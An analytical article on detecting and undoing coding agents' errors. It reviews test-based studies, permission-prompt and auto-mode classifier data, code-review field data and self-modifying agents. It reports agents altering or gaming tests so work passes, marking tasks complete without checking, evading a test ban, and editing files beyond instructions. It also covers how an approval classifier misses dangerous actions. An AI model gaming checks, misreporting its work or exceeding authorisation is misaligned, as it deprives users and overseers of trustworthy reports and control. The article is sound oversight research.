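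Neither experiment measured whether undo makes agents less careful. In one of the eleven YoloFS tasks, Claude Code without undo took a suspicious program apart to examine it and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it ran the program, saw the damage and undid it. Both approaches protected the files, and one task isn't enough to show how agents usually behave. But if agents with undo generally check less before they act, they will also take more risks with actions that no snapshot covers.

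## Experiments on automated tests

Someone or something has to notice a mistake before it can be undone, and in software automated tests usually do this. Researchers have varied which tests an agent can see, whether it may run them, and what it learns about the results. With strong models, an outside check reduced the number of errors that remained, while tests the agents wrote themselves made little measurable difference. In one experiment with a small model, the reported benefit was much larger, a 70 percent cut in the rate of broken tests, but this figure depends almost entirely on two tasks.

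Many of these experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, then submits a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, along with regression tests, which should pass both before and after the fix.

### A map from code to tests

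A large project can have thousands of tests. Running them all after every edit is slow, but running only the tests next to the edited file misses code elsewhere that depends on it. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that agents with a fixed sequence of steps nearly always ran regression tests but struggled to pick relevant ones. Only 4 percent of one agent's choices were relevant, compared with 45 percent of another's.

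*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that chooses tests in advance. It reads a project's Python files without running them and records which functions call each other and which files import each other. It then links tests to code, mainly by name, so `test_pricing.py` would be linked to `pricing.py`. If several files fit, it picks the one in the nearest folder.

The tool scores each link to decide which tests are most at risk from a change:

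*score = 0.7 × weight of the link type + 0.3 × confidence in the link*

A test that directly exercises the changed code has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, which combine to give 0.97. A test that only imports the changed file has a weight of 0.50 and a confidence of 0.45, which give 0.49. The tool selects up to 50 tests by default and writes the links to a plain text file. After editing `pricing.py`, the agent searches this file for that name, runs the tests it finds, and repairs any failures before submitting the patch. The map can miss connections that arise only when the program runs, and it can't include tests that nobody has written.

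### Results on 100 tasks

Alonso and colleagues tested the idea on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter so that it fits on a home computer. The model could process only 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) at a time and had 15 minutes per task. In one condition, the agent received an ordinary prompt. In another, the prompt also included instructions to write tests before the code (test-driven development). In the last, the agent received these instructions and the map.

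| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Regression tests run on the patches | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Regression tests failed | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share failed | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke something | 26 | 25 | 25 |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that a small model needs to be told which tests to check, and that instructions on how to work can do harm. They give part of the credit to a 20-line instruction file. However, they also describe shortening this file from 107 lines as a later improvement, so it is unclear which version the agent used here.

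### The tasks behind the headline

With the map, 407 fewer tests failed than with the ordinary prompt. One task from astropy, a library for astronomers, accounts for 310 of these. The patch written with the ordinary prompt broke all 322 of the task's regression tests, and the one written with the map broke 12. Another astropy task accounts for 80 more. The patch written with the ordinary prompt broke all 80 of its tests, while the agent with the map submitted no patch. The benchmark doesn't test missing patches, so this counted as zero failures.

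Even the large improvement on the first astropy task may not be due to the map. The agent with test-first instructions and no map broke only 4 of the 322 tests.

The apparent harm from test-first instructions also comes from a few tasks. On three Django tasks, the agent with these instructions broke all 603 regression tests. With the ordinary prompt, it caused 4 failures on one of the three and produced no patch for the other two. Excluding these five tasks from the totals removes nearly all the differences.

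| Share of regression tests failed | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Without the two astropy tasks | 1.81% | 9.36% | 1.74% |
| Without the three Django tasks either | 1.84% | 1.59% | 1.74% |

Leaving out tasks after seeing the results isn't a fair way to estimate an effect, but counting patches instead of failed tests gives a better idea of how much evidence there is. The tests within a task aren't independent, because one mistake that stops a file from loading can make all of them fail. Without the map, 26 of 86 patches broke something (30 percent), and with it, 25 of 74 did (34 percent). Alonso and colleagues did not run significance tests. They report these figures too, but prefer the count of failed tests because it reflects severity, and a patch that breaks 322 tests can be much worse than one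 that breaks a single test.

With the map, the agent left 26 tasks without a patch instead of 14. The paper also suggests that the map made the agent more cautious, but the agent with test-first instructions alone left 25 tasks without a patch, so the map is very unlikely to be the reason.

A second experiment used 25 tasks, a newer Qwen model and a different harness. No patch broke anything with or without the map, so this experiment provides no evidence about regressions. The agent solved six tasks without the map and eight with it, gaining four and losing two.

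For someone who runs a small, compressed model at home, a map of this kind takes little effort and is worth trying, but the experiment doesn't establish that it prevents breakage. Long instructions could plausibly hurt such a model by taking up room it needs for code, but the evidence is mixed. Cutting the instruction file to 20 lines raised the share of solved tasks from 12 to 50 percent in a small trial, while shortening a different prompt lowered it from 30 to 20 percent.

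We can't draw conclusions from these results about how the map or test-first instructions would affect current frontier models. Those models can process far more text, so a hundred lines of instructions hardly matter, and they may already choose tests better. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from test-first instructions may not appear in such models.

### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the best evidence on stronger models. It tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request started a new conversation and built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. The agent could write and run its own tests. After each request, a separate program ran hidden tests based on the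 original developers' tests, but the agent received no information about the results.

The models completed about 95 percent of requests when each request started from the developers' own code. But on average, only 51 percent of chains ended with every hidden test passing, ranging from 39 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 percent for Opus 5.5, and only 39 percent of chains were free of errors from start to finish. Small error rates add up, since an agent that gets 95 percent of requests right has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of getting 20 in a row right.

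The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, but these tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. An unnoticed mistake then made later ones more likely. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 94 percent of requests when no earlier request was still failing, 89 percent when one was, and 69 percent when three or more were. Some of this decline occurs because mistakes tend to cluster around difficult requests. To separate this effect from that of earlier mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' code, and the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower.

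They then varied how much outside feedback the agent received. When a request failed, the agent learned only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair its work. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent. Across the ten models, the gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points and was statistically clear for seven. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke by 3 to 9 points.

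In the formula for undo, the message made detection perfect (*d* = 1), so the outcome depended only on the share of errors the agent could fix. Depending on the model, agents fixed 28 to 60 percent of newly failing tests after the message, compared with 8 to 30 percent without it. Even with perfect detection, at least 40 percent of these failures therefore remained after one attempt.

More detailed feedback helped more. In a comparison with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, one round of feedback that named the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds of plain rejection. After eight rounds of plain rejection, more than 40 percent of the faulty requests remained faulty.

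GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 also succeeded 4 to 5 percentage points more often on a new request when they could see the tests for earlier requests in the project. The tests for the new request stayed hidden. Part of the benefit probably came from information rather than error detection, because the visible tests also showed names and conventions that the new request assumed.

False alarms did little harm when they were infrequent. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected one correct submission in ten, the share of completed chains fell by at most 2 percentage points. About 98 percent of the unnecessary repairs left the code working. When they rejected half of the correct submissions, the false alarms cancelled most of the benefit of real feedback.

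Having a second model judge the code was a poor substitute for the hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of the ten models to judge finished code and let it write and run tests. The lenient models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the faulty versions, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct versions.

Few people have a hidden test for every request, so the experiment shows what a very good check can achieve rather than a typical one. Many of the projects were also small, with a median of about 420 lines of code at the start.

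### Forbidding tests and asking for more

If agents' own tests catch few mistakes, taking them away should make little difference. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 3,000 runs on 200 SWE-bench tasks, comparing five rules that ranged from a ban on running tests to unrestricted use. The agents were Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.5), Codex (running GPT-5.2) and the open-source OpenCode (running a small model).

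| Agent | Solved with tests forbidden | Solved with unrestricted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 127 of 200 | 131 of 200 |
| Codex | 147 of 200 | 148 of 200 |
| OpenCode with a small model | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

Lin and colleagues first banned Claude Code from running tests through an instruction, backed only by missing software libraries. The ban saved more than half of its tokens and about half of its time, but Claude Code didn't fully obey and still got a usable test result in roughly two out of five tasks on average. When the harness blocked the test commands, Claude Code solved 63 of 100 tasks, compared with 67 when it could test freely. This difference is not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit from testing of a few percentage points.

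The failed runs may explain why running tests helped so little. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed whether tests were forbidden or allowed. When Claude Code tested its patch on these tasks, its own tests passed at least once in 81 percent of cases, and when Codex did so, they passed at least once in every case. These percentages are approximate because the study gives inconsistent totals for these tasks. An agent that misunderstands a task can easily repeat the misunderstanding in its test. If the web shop's agent believes that free shipping starts at 500, it will write a test that expects a customer with an order of 60 to pay for shipping, and the test will pass.

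The small model, by contrast, rarely wrote a patch that passed even its own tests. It did best when its instructions allowed only one test run, solving 31 tasks instead of 20. Lin and colleagues think the output of repeated test runs crowded the code out of its limited context.

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions given to four models, encouraging two to write new test files and telling the other two not to. They then compared each model's results with its earlier ones on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

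| Model | Change in instructions | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

These differences aren't significant either, but both models that had to stop writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks. For Kimi, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. It also used half as much input text. GPT-5.2's total didn't change because it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. All the agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment concerns only the value of new ones.

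Many of the new test files did little automatic checking. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 5 statements that checked a result and 20 that only displayed a value. Displayed values can help an agent understand a program, but the agent has to judge for itself whether they are right.

Improving the tests an agent writes may help even when adding more tests doesn't. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a harness that makes the model work out the expected result before it writes a test. With MiniMax-M3, adding this step raised the share of solved tasks from 61 to 68 percent. The agent wrote and ran tests both with and without this step, so the difference came from the reasoning behind the tests.

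Some tasks depend much more on running code than these bug fixes do. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write programs that search other software for security flaws. Their success rate was substantially lower when they couldn't see the output of their builds and analyses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing this output, because the runs also differed in date, context limits and tool access. But a large effect is plausible, because a program written for a complicated analysis tool may fail for reasons that are hard to see by reading the code.

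### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

A passing test suite can mislead because it checks too little. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written it.

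METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68 percent of the human patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had already merged. METR therefore counts a 68 percent acceptance rate as a score of 100 percent, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate scores 50 percent. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

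The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but others because of poor style or disregard for the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to criticism. Measuring rejections in everyday projects, where agents can revise their work, requires field data.

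Tests can also measure the wrong thing. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined successive releases of an agent's harness. The releases passed the project's more than 300 tests and its other CI checks, yet some made the agent less effective or more expensive to run. The tests checked whether the software worked, but none measured how well the agent performed its tasks. The same problem arises when an agent edits its own instructions, because testing that the file loads doesn't show whether the new instructions are any good.

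### Tests that reject correct patches

A test suite can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4 percent).

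In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs, although its description covered only one. Another 5.1 percent of the tasks had other faults.

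OpenAI audited only hard tasks, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks, more than the 5 to 10 percent that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, turned out to have similar problems. OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to confirm one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

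Because of these flaws, some patches that passed the agents' own tests but failed the official ones may have been correct, in which case the figures from Lin and colleagues overstate how often the agents were misled by their own tests. Agents also tend to fail flawed tasks under every condition, which makes any benefit of testing harder to detect.

Running tests could help more on unfamiliar code than in these experiments, because a model that remembers a fix has less need to test it. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Lin and colleagues found little sign of word-for-word recall, since only 24 percent of Claude Code's patches and 1 percent of Codex's were identical with and without tests, but a model can remember the idea behind a fix without reproducing its text.

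### Tests that an agent can change

An agent can also make a suite pass by altering the tests, or by writing code that satisfies them without doing what the user asked. In the pass rate, both look the same as a real repair. SWE-bench and BOBA don't show how often agents try this, because their final grading uses tests that the agent can't reach. Measuring it requires tasks that no honest solution can pass, so that every pass is suspicious. OpenAI's audit unintentionally came close to such a test. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case the model's reasoning showed that it knew details from the software's later release notes. Because this is evidence of prior knowledge rather than tampering, it doesn't provide a tampering rate.

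The usual remedy is to keep the tests that decide the outcome where the agent can't edit them. Cuadron and Gupta ran theirs in a separate container, an isolated environment that received only the code the agent had committed. While building the benchmark, they found several ways to defeat the grading program and changed it to reject them. When Alonso and colleagues let an agent improve their tool, they protected the evaluation script more lightly, by making it read-only and recording its checksum. A read-only setting is weak protection on a home computer, because an agent with the owner's rights can usually remove it.

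Protecting the tests doesn't make them better, and an agent can still tailor its code to tests it can read. Hiding some tests prevents this but also withholds useful information, since the BOBA agents repaired more when they knew which test had failed. A team can let the agent read most of the tests and keep a few hidden for the final gate.

A team also can't prohibit all changes to tests. If the web shop decides to raise its free shipping limit to 500, the old test has to change too. The agent can propose the new test, but a person should approve it separately from the code, because a weaker check is easy to miss in a diff that changes both.

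## Field data on approval prompts, code review and continuous integration

Field data come from everyday work rather than experiments. The main sources are usage statistics from the companies that make the agents and records of the changes that programmers propose, review and merge. These data show that people approve almost everything an agent asks to do. At one company that doubled its output with AI, people review a much smaller share of the code than before. Field data show less about errors, because people approve requests and merge or revert changes for many reasons.

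### How often people approve

Human approval failed in 105 of the 290 damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A few reports had both problems.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026, the share was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic measured both figures on its own product and published them to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

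A perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 percent of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a user may reject a harmless plan if they prefer another approach.

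Many users bypass some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and 62 percent had at some point switched off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in roughly 20 percent of their sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. But the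 study compares accounts with different amounts of experience, so part of the difference may reflect who keeps using the program.

The most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, so the number of interruptions isn't a count of errors either. Watching an agent also works only if there is time to react, and the clean-up script in the September incident finished in under two minutes.

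### One dangerous prompt among many

Anthropic commissioned a test that provides better evidence on attention. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer.

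| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. The two checks also tended to miss the same commands, an overlap that is rarely measured. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but would have caught about 17 at the rate they caught the others. Adding the testers to auto mode would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

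The testers also became less careful, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

They weren't working on their own projects, however, and people might pay more attention when a command could delete their own files. The test also counts only misses, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. A fair evaluation of auto mode would have to count false alarms too.

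### What automatic approval misses

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project without further checks. A classifier model decides whether to allow almost everything else, including most shell commands. A fast filter first allows or flags each of these actions, and the model reasons through the flagged ones before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. This prevents the agent's arguments, or text from a hostile web page it has read, from influencing the classifier to approve a command. But the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a piece of information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up.

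Anthropic tested an early version on actions from its own employees' sessions and on invented attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data thefts allowed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be roughly 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

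When dangerous actions are rare, most blocked actions are harmless, even if the false alarm rate is low. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous, a classifier with the rates in the table blocks about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions. These false alarms are tolerable because the agent learns why its action was blocked and can usually find another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

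Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a test by the safety company Apollo Research, the share of artificial attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent, although the attacks tested included some that Anthropic had used to make the improvements.

In auto mode, Anthropic lets edits inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control. That reasoning fails if the project has no version history or the user never looks at the diff.

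Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as the deletion of rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in what they work on and how careful they are. A difference in how many sessions are flagged can also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, including six with severe harm, and the safety systems flag all six. If they flag 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, severe harm makes up 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the flagged automatic ones, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic published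 these shares for its own data but not the counts behind them.

### Fewer prompts, or a person at the last step

Every unnecessary prompt uses up attention that users may need for a prompt about a dangerous action. Zhong and colleagues therefore designed YoloFS to prompt only for sensitive files and to present all changes for one review at the end. Anthropic also wants fewer prompts, but has a classifier make most of the decisions.

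It makes sense to have a person approve irreversible actions, because a mistake missed there does lasting harm, and because the classifier's typical mistake is about consent, which the user can judge better than any model. Asking would also take little of the user's time. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 actions. This estimate is rough, because Claude classified each call without seeing the customer's whole system, and agents that edit many files in a row make up a large share of the sample. An agent that mainly answers customers' emails would have to ask far more often.

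This proposal's weak point is that it relies on people to reject dangerous commands. Even early in a session, the testers approved more than 80 percent of them, so making prompts rarer may not be enough. People might do better if the prompt described the command's effect, for instance "deletes 7,000 files outside the project", instead of showing the command. Neither Anthropic nor Zhong and colleagues tested this with real users. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

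### Which pull requests get merged

Code review usually happens on a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss and test before merging it or closing it unmerged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects. Five agents had produced 9,428 of them by November 2025, so the results describe older models.

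| Author | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin, an agent by Cognition | 1,355 | 38% |
| All five agents | 9,428 | 77% |
| People | about 211,000 | about 85% |

The average for the agents depends heavily on Codex, which supplied almost two thirds of their pull requests. Without Codex, the average falls to about 55 percent. The ranking of the agents is also unreliable, because they worked in different projects and some projects merge changes more readily than others. When the researchers accounted for the project, Claude Code ranked above Codex, although the difference could be due to chance.

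Two pull requests show why the merge rate is a poor measure of errors. A developer closed one by Codex after about five weeks because a necessary function was still missing, although he thought Codex had done "a decent job". In another project, a maintainer merged one by Devin only after telling the agent twice to leave a file alone. The first counts as a failure in the merge rate and the second as a success, even though Devin made a mistake.

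Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as the people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. This comparison comes closer to measuring the errors that stay in the code. But reviewers had already filtered out some bad changes, and the agents' most common tasks were documentation (where changes rarely break a program), updates to software libraries, and tests.

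### Who still reads the code

According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median open-source project merges almost nothing without a review, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Projects that do skip reviews seem to choose by risk. They merged 69 percent of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. For changes by people, the rate varied only between 8 and 14 percent. Because most of the agents' test changes go unreviewed, these projects have little protection against an agent that weakens a test.

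*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably account for it. Some of the pull requests with no sign of AI use may also contain AI-written code.

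The same study found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, on all types of pull request. They may be reading less carefully, but the rate would also fall if they wrote the same number of comments on longer changes.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technical head of a medium-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target after ten months, and the way it reviewed code changed considerably in that time.

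| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it. Colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months served as a control group. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by about 46 percent at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The exact size remains uncertain because developers chose when to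 start using AI and how much to use it. Newer models also appeared during the period, the company moved from Cursor to Claude Code, and towards the end it began to approve some changes automatically.

The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the unmerged share therefore rose from 9 to 15 percent. Because output also increased, the number of unmerged pull requests per developer per month rose from about two to between six and seven. Some may contain errors that reviewers caught, while others may be experiments that developers abandoned because trying something had become easy.

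The researchers warn against using the merge rate to measure quality, because the review process changed along with the code. Pull requests merged in 2026 were less likely to have had a human reader than those merged in 2024.

### Why a flat revert rate can mislead

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that reverts miss many defects. People have to notice an error before they can revert it, and fewer people were reading the code, so the revert rate could stay the same while errors increased.

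| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong changes | 40 (4%) | 120 (6%) |
| Noticed and reverted | 20 (2%) | 40 (2%) |
| Errors kept | 20 | 80 |

Developers can also fix an error with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones because they didn't have the company's list of reported problems.

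In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison leaves out repairs by colleagues and faults that take longer to appear.

The study also reports that after the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. AI therefore wrote relatively few of the reversals, but the figure doesn't show how often people had to reverse AI-written changes.

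The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had no spending limits on AI tools and many new projects. Adopting AI had little measurable effect on output in its older code, so a company that mostly maintains old software might gain less output from AI, and its results on errors could also differ.

### Changes the agent did not check

An agent can check its own change before anyone reviews it. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) measured how often this happened in 45 sessions of ordinary work, in which one developer used VS Code's Copilot agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes, and their program searched each of these for any check after the last edit, such as running the changed program, building it or opening it in a browser.

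The program found no check in 25.1 percent of these episodes. To estimate its accuracy, Khan examined 30 episodes with each label. The label "unverified" was right in 25 of them and the label "verified" in 29. The corrected share is therefore:

*0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 = 0.234*

This gives 23.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 17.1 to 35.7. The result depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the program, which missed many informal checks, labelled 42.1 percent of the episodes as unverified. Formal tests made up only 4.5 percent of all checks, while running the changed program made up 40.3 percent.

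Agents' to-do lists were even less reliable. Of 322 items that the agent marked as completed after editing files, 186 (57.8 percent) were marked without any check after the edit. A user relying on the list would have assumed that this work was finished and tested.

Whether a change was verified doesn't determine whether it is correct. Some of these edits may have been too simple to need a check, and the developer may have tested others by hand. CI could also have caught an error later. The study has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people check their own edits more often. It covers a single developer and is presented as a pilot rather than an estimate for agents in general. It also uses the result to argue for a monitoring system that the same researchers designed.

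### One maintainer's tests and rules

The developer of KubeStellar Console, a program for managing groups of servers, describes a more deliberate use of tests in an article published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). He built the program alone with two coding agents. After two very productive weeks, the agents began to overwrite earlier design decisions and edit files he hadn't mentioned, and he spent more time reverting changes than reviewing them.

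He responded by writing down his rules, including a guide to the most common reasons he rejected the agents' work. He then added 32 sets of tests that run every night and a total of 63 automated CI workflows. Over 82 days, he accepted about 81 percent of pull requests.

The article doesn't give an acceptance rate from before these changes, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The separate effects of the rules and tests are also unknown, because he added them within a few months of each other. He says the improvement didn't come from a better model, but he had no comparison project to confirm this. He also set the rules and decided most of what counted as acceptable.

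The mix of tasks also changed. His system recorded the acceptance rate for each type of work and shifted effort towards the more successful types. It stopped one type after he had merged 11 pull requests and closed 129. This is a sensible way to save time, but it raises the overall acceptance rate even if the agents make as many mistakes as before on each type of task. For example, if 405 of 500 pull requests of other types were merged, dropping the unsuccessful type would raise the overall rate from 65 to 81 percent.

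His most useful finding for other projects concerns unreliable tests. One drag-and-drop test passed only about 85 percent of the time because of a timing problem, which took him three days to fix. A programmer can rerun such a test, but as an automatic gate it blocks about one good change in seven. With four independent tests this unreliable, almost half of all good changes would fail at least one.

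### Version control habits in DORA's surveys

DORA's research, which compares many teams, associates frequent commits with higher individual effectiveness, especially when people use AI. It also finds that AI use is more strongly associated with better team performance in teams that often use rollbacks. But it often finds less stable software delivery in organisations that adopt AI.

These findings fit the view that being able to undo changes makes it safer to experiment, but they don't prove it. Teams that commit often may also have better tests, smaller tasks or more experienced developers. DORA's guide to version control doesn't state how large the effects are, and neither individual effectiveness nor team performance is a count of errors. Frequent rollbacks are particularly hard to interpret. A team may roll back often because it notices mistakes early and can reverse them easily, or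 because its agents make many mistakes.

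## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and code

An agent can usually help repair a web shop it has broken, but it may not start again after breaking its own code. If it damages its own instructions or tests, it may keep working but judge every later change less well.

Such damage can add up quickly. In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 100 changes to itself each month. Ten are wrong, and its tests catch eight of those. If one of the two missed errors halves the share of errors that the tests catch, the agent keeps six errors the next month. If the other also doubles the number of errors the agent makes, it keeps twelve. In the BOBA experiment, old errors in the code also made new ones more likely, but the hidden tests remained as effective as before.

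Developers have built several agents that rewrite their own instructions and code. The developers use version control, automated tests and quality gates as safeguards, but they also have to decide which parts of these safeguards the agent may change.

### How a change goes live in Ouroboros

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent that keeps its source code, prompts, tools and review program in one Git repository and can edit most of it. Each accepted commit becomes part of the program that handles later tasks. The longest-running documented copy, Hope, has talked with people by chat, voice and email since February 2026. They can report faults and suggest features, but Hope decides what to change.

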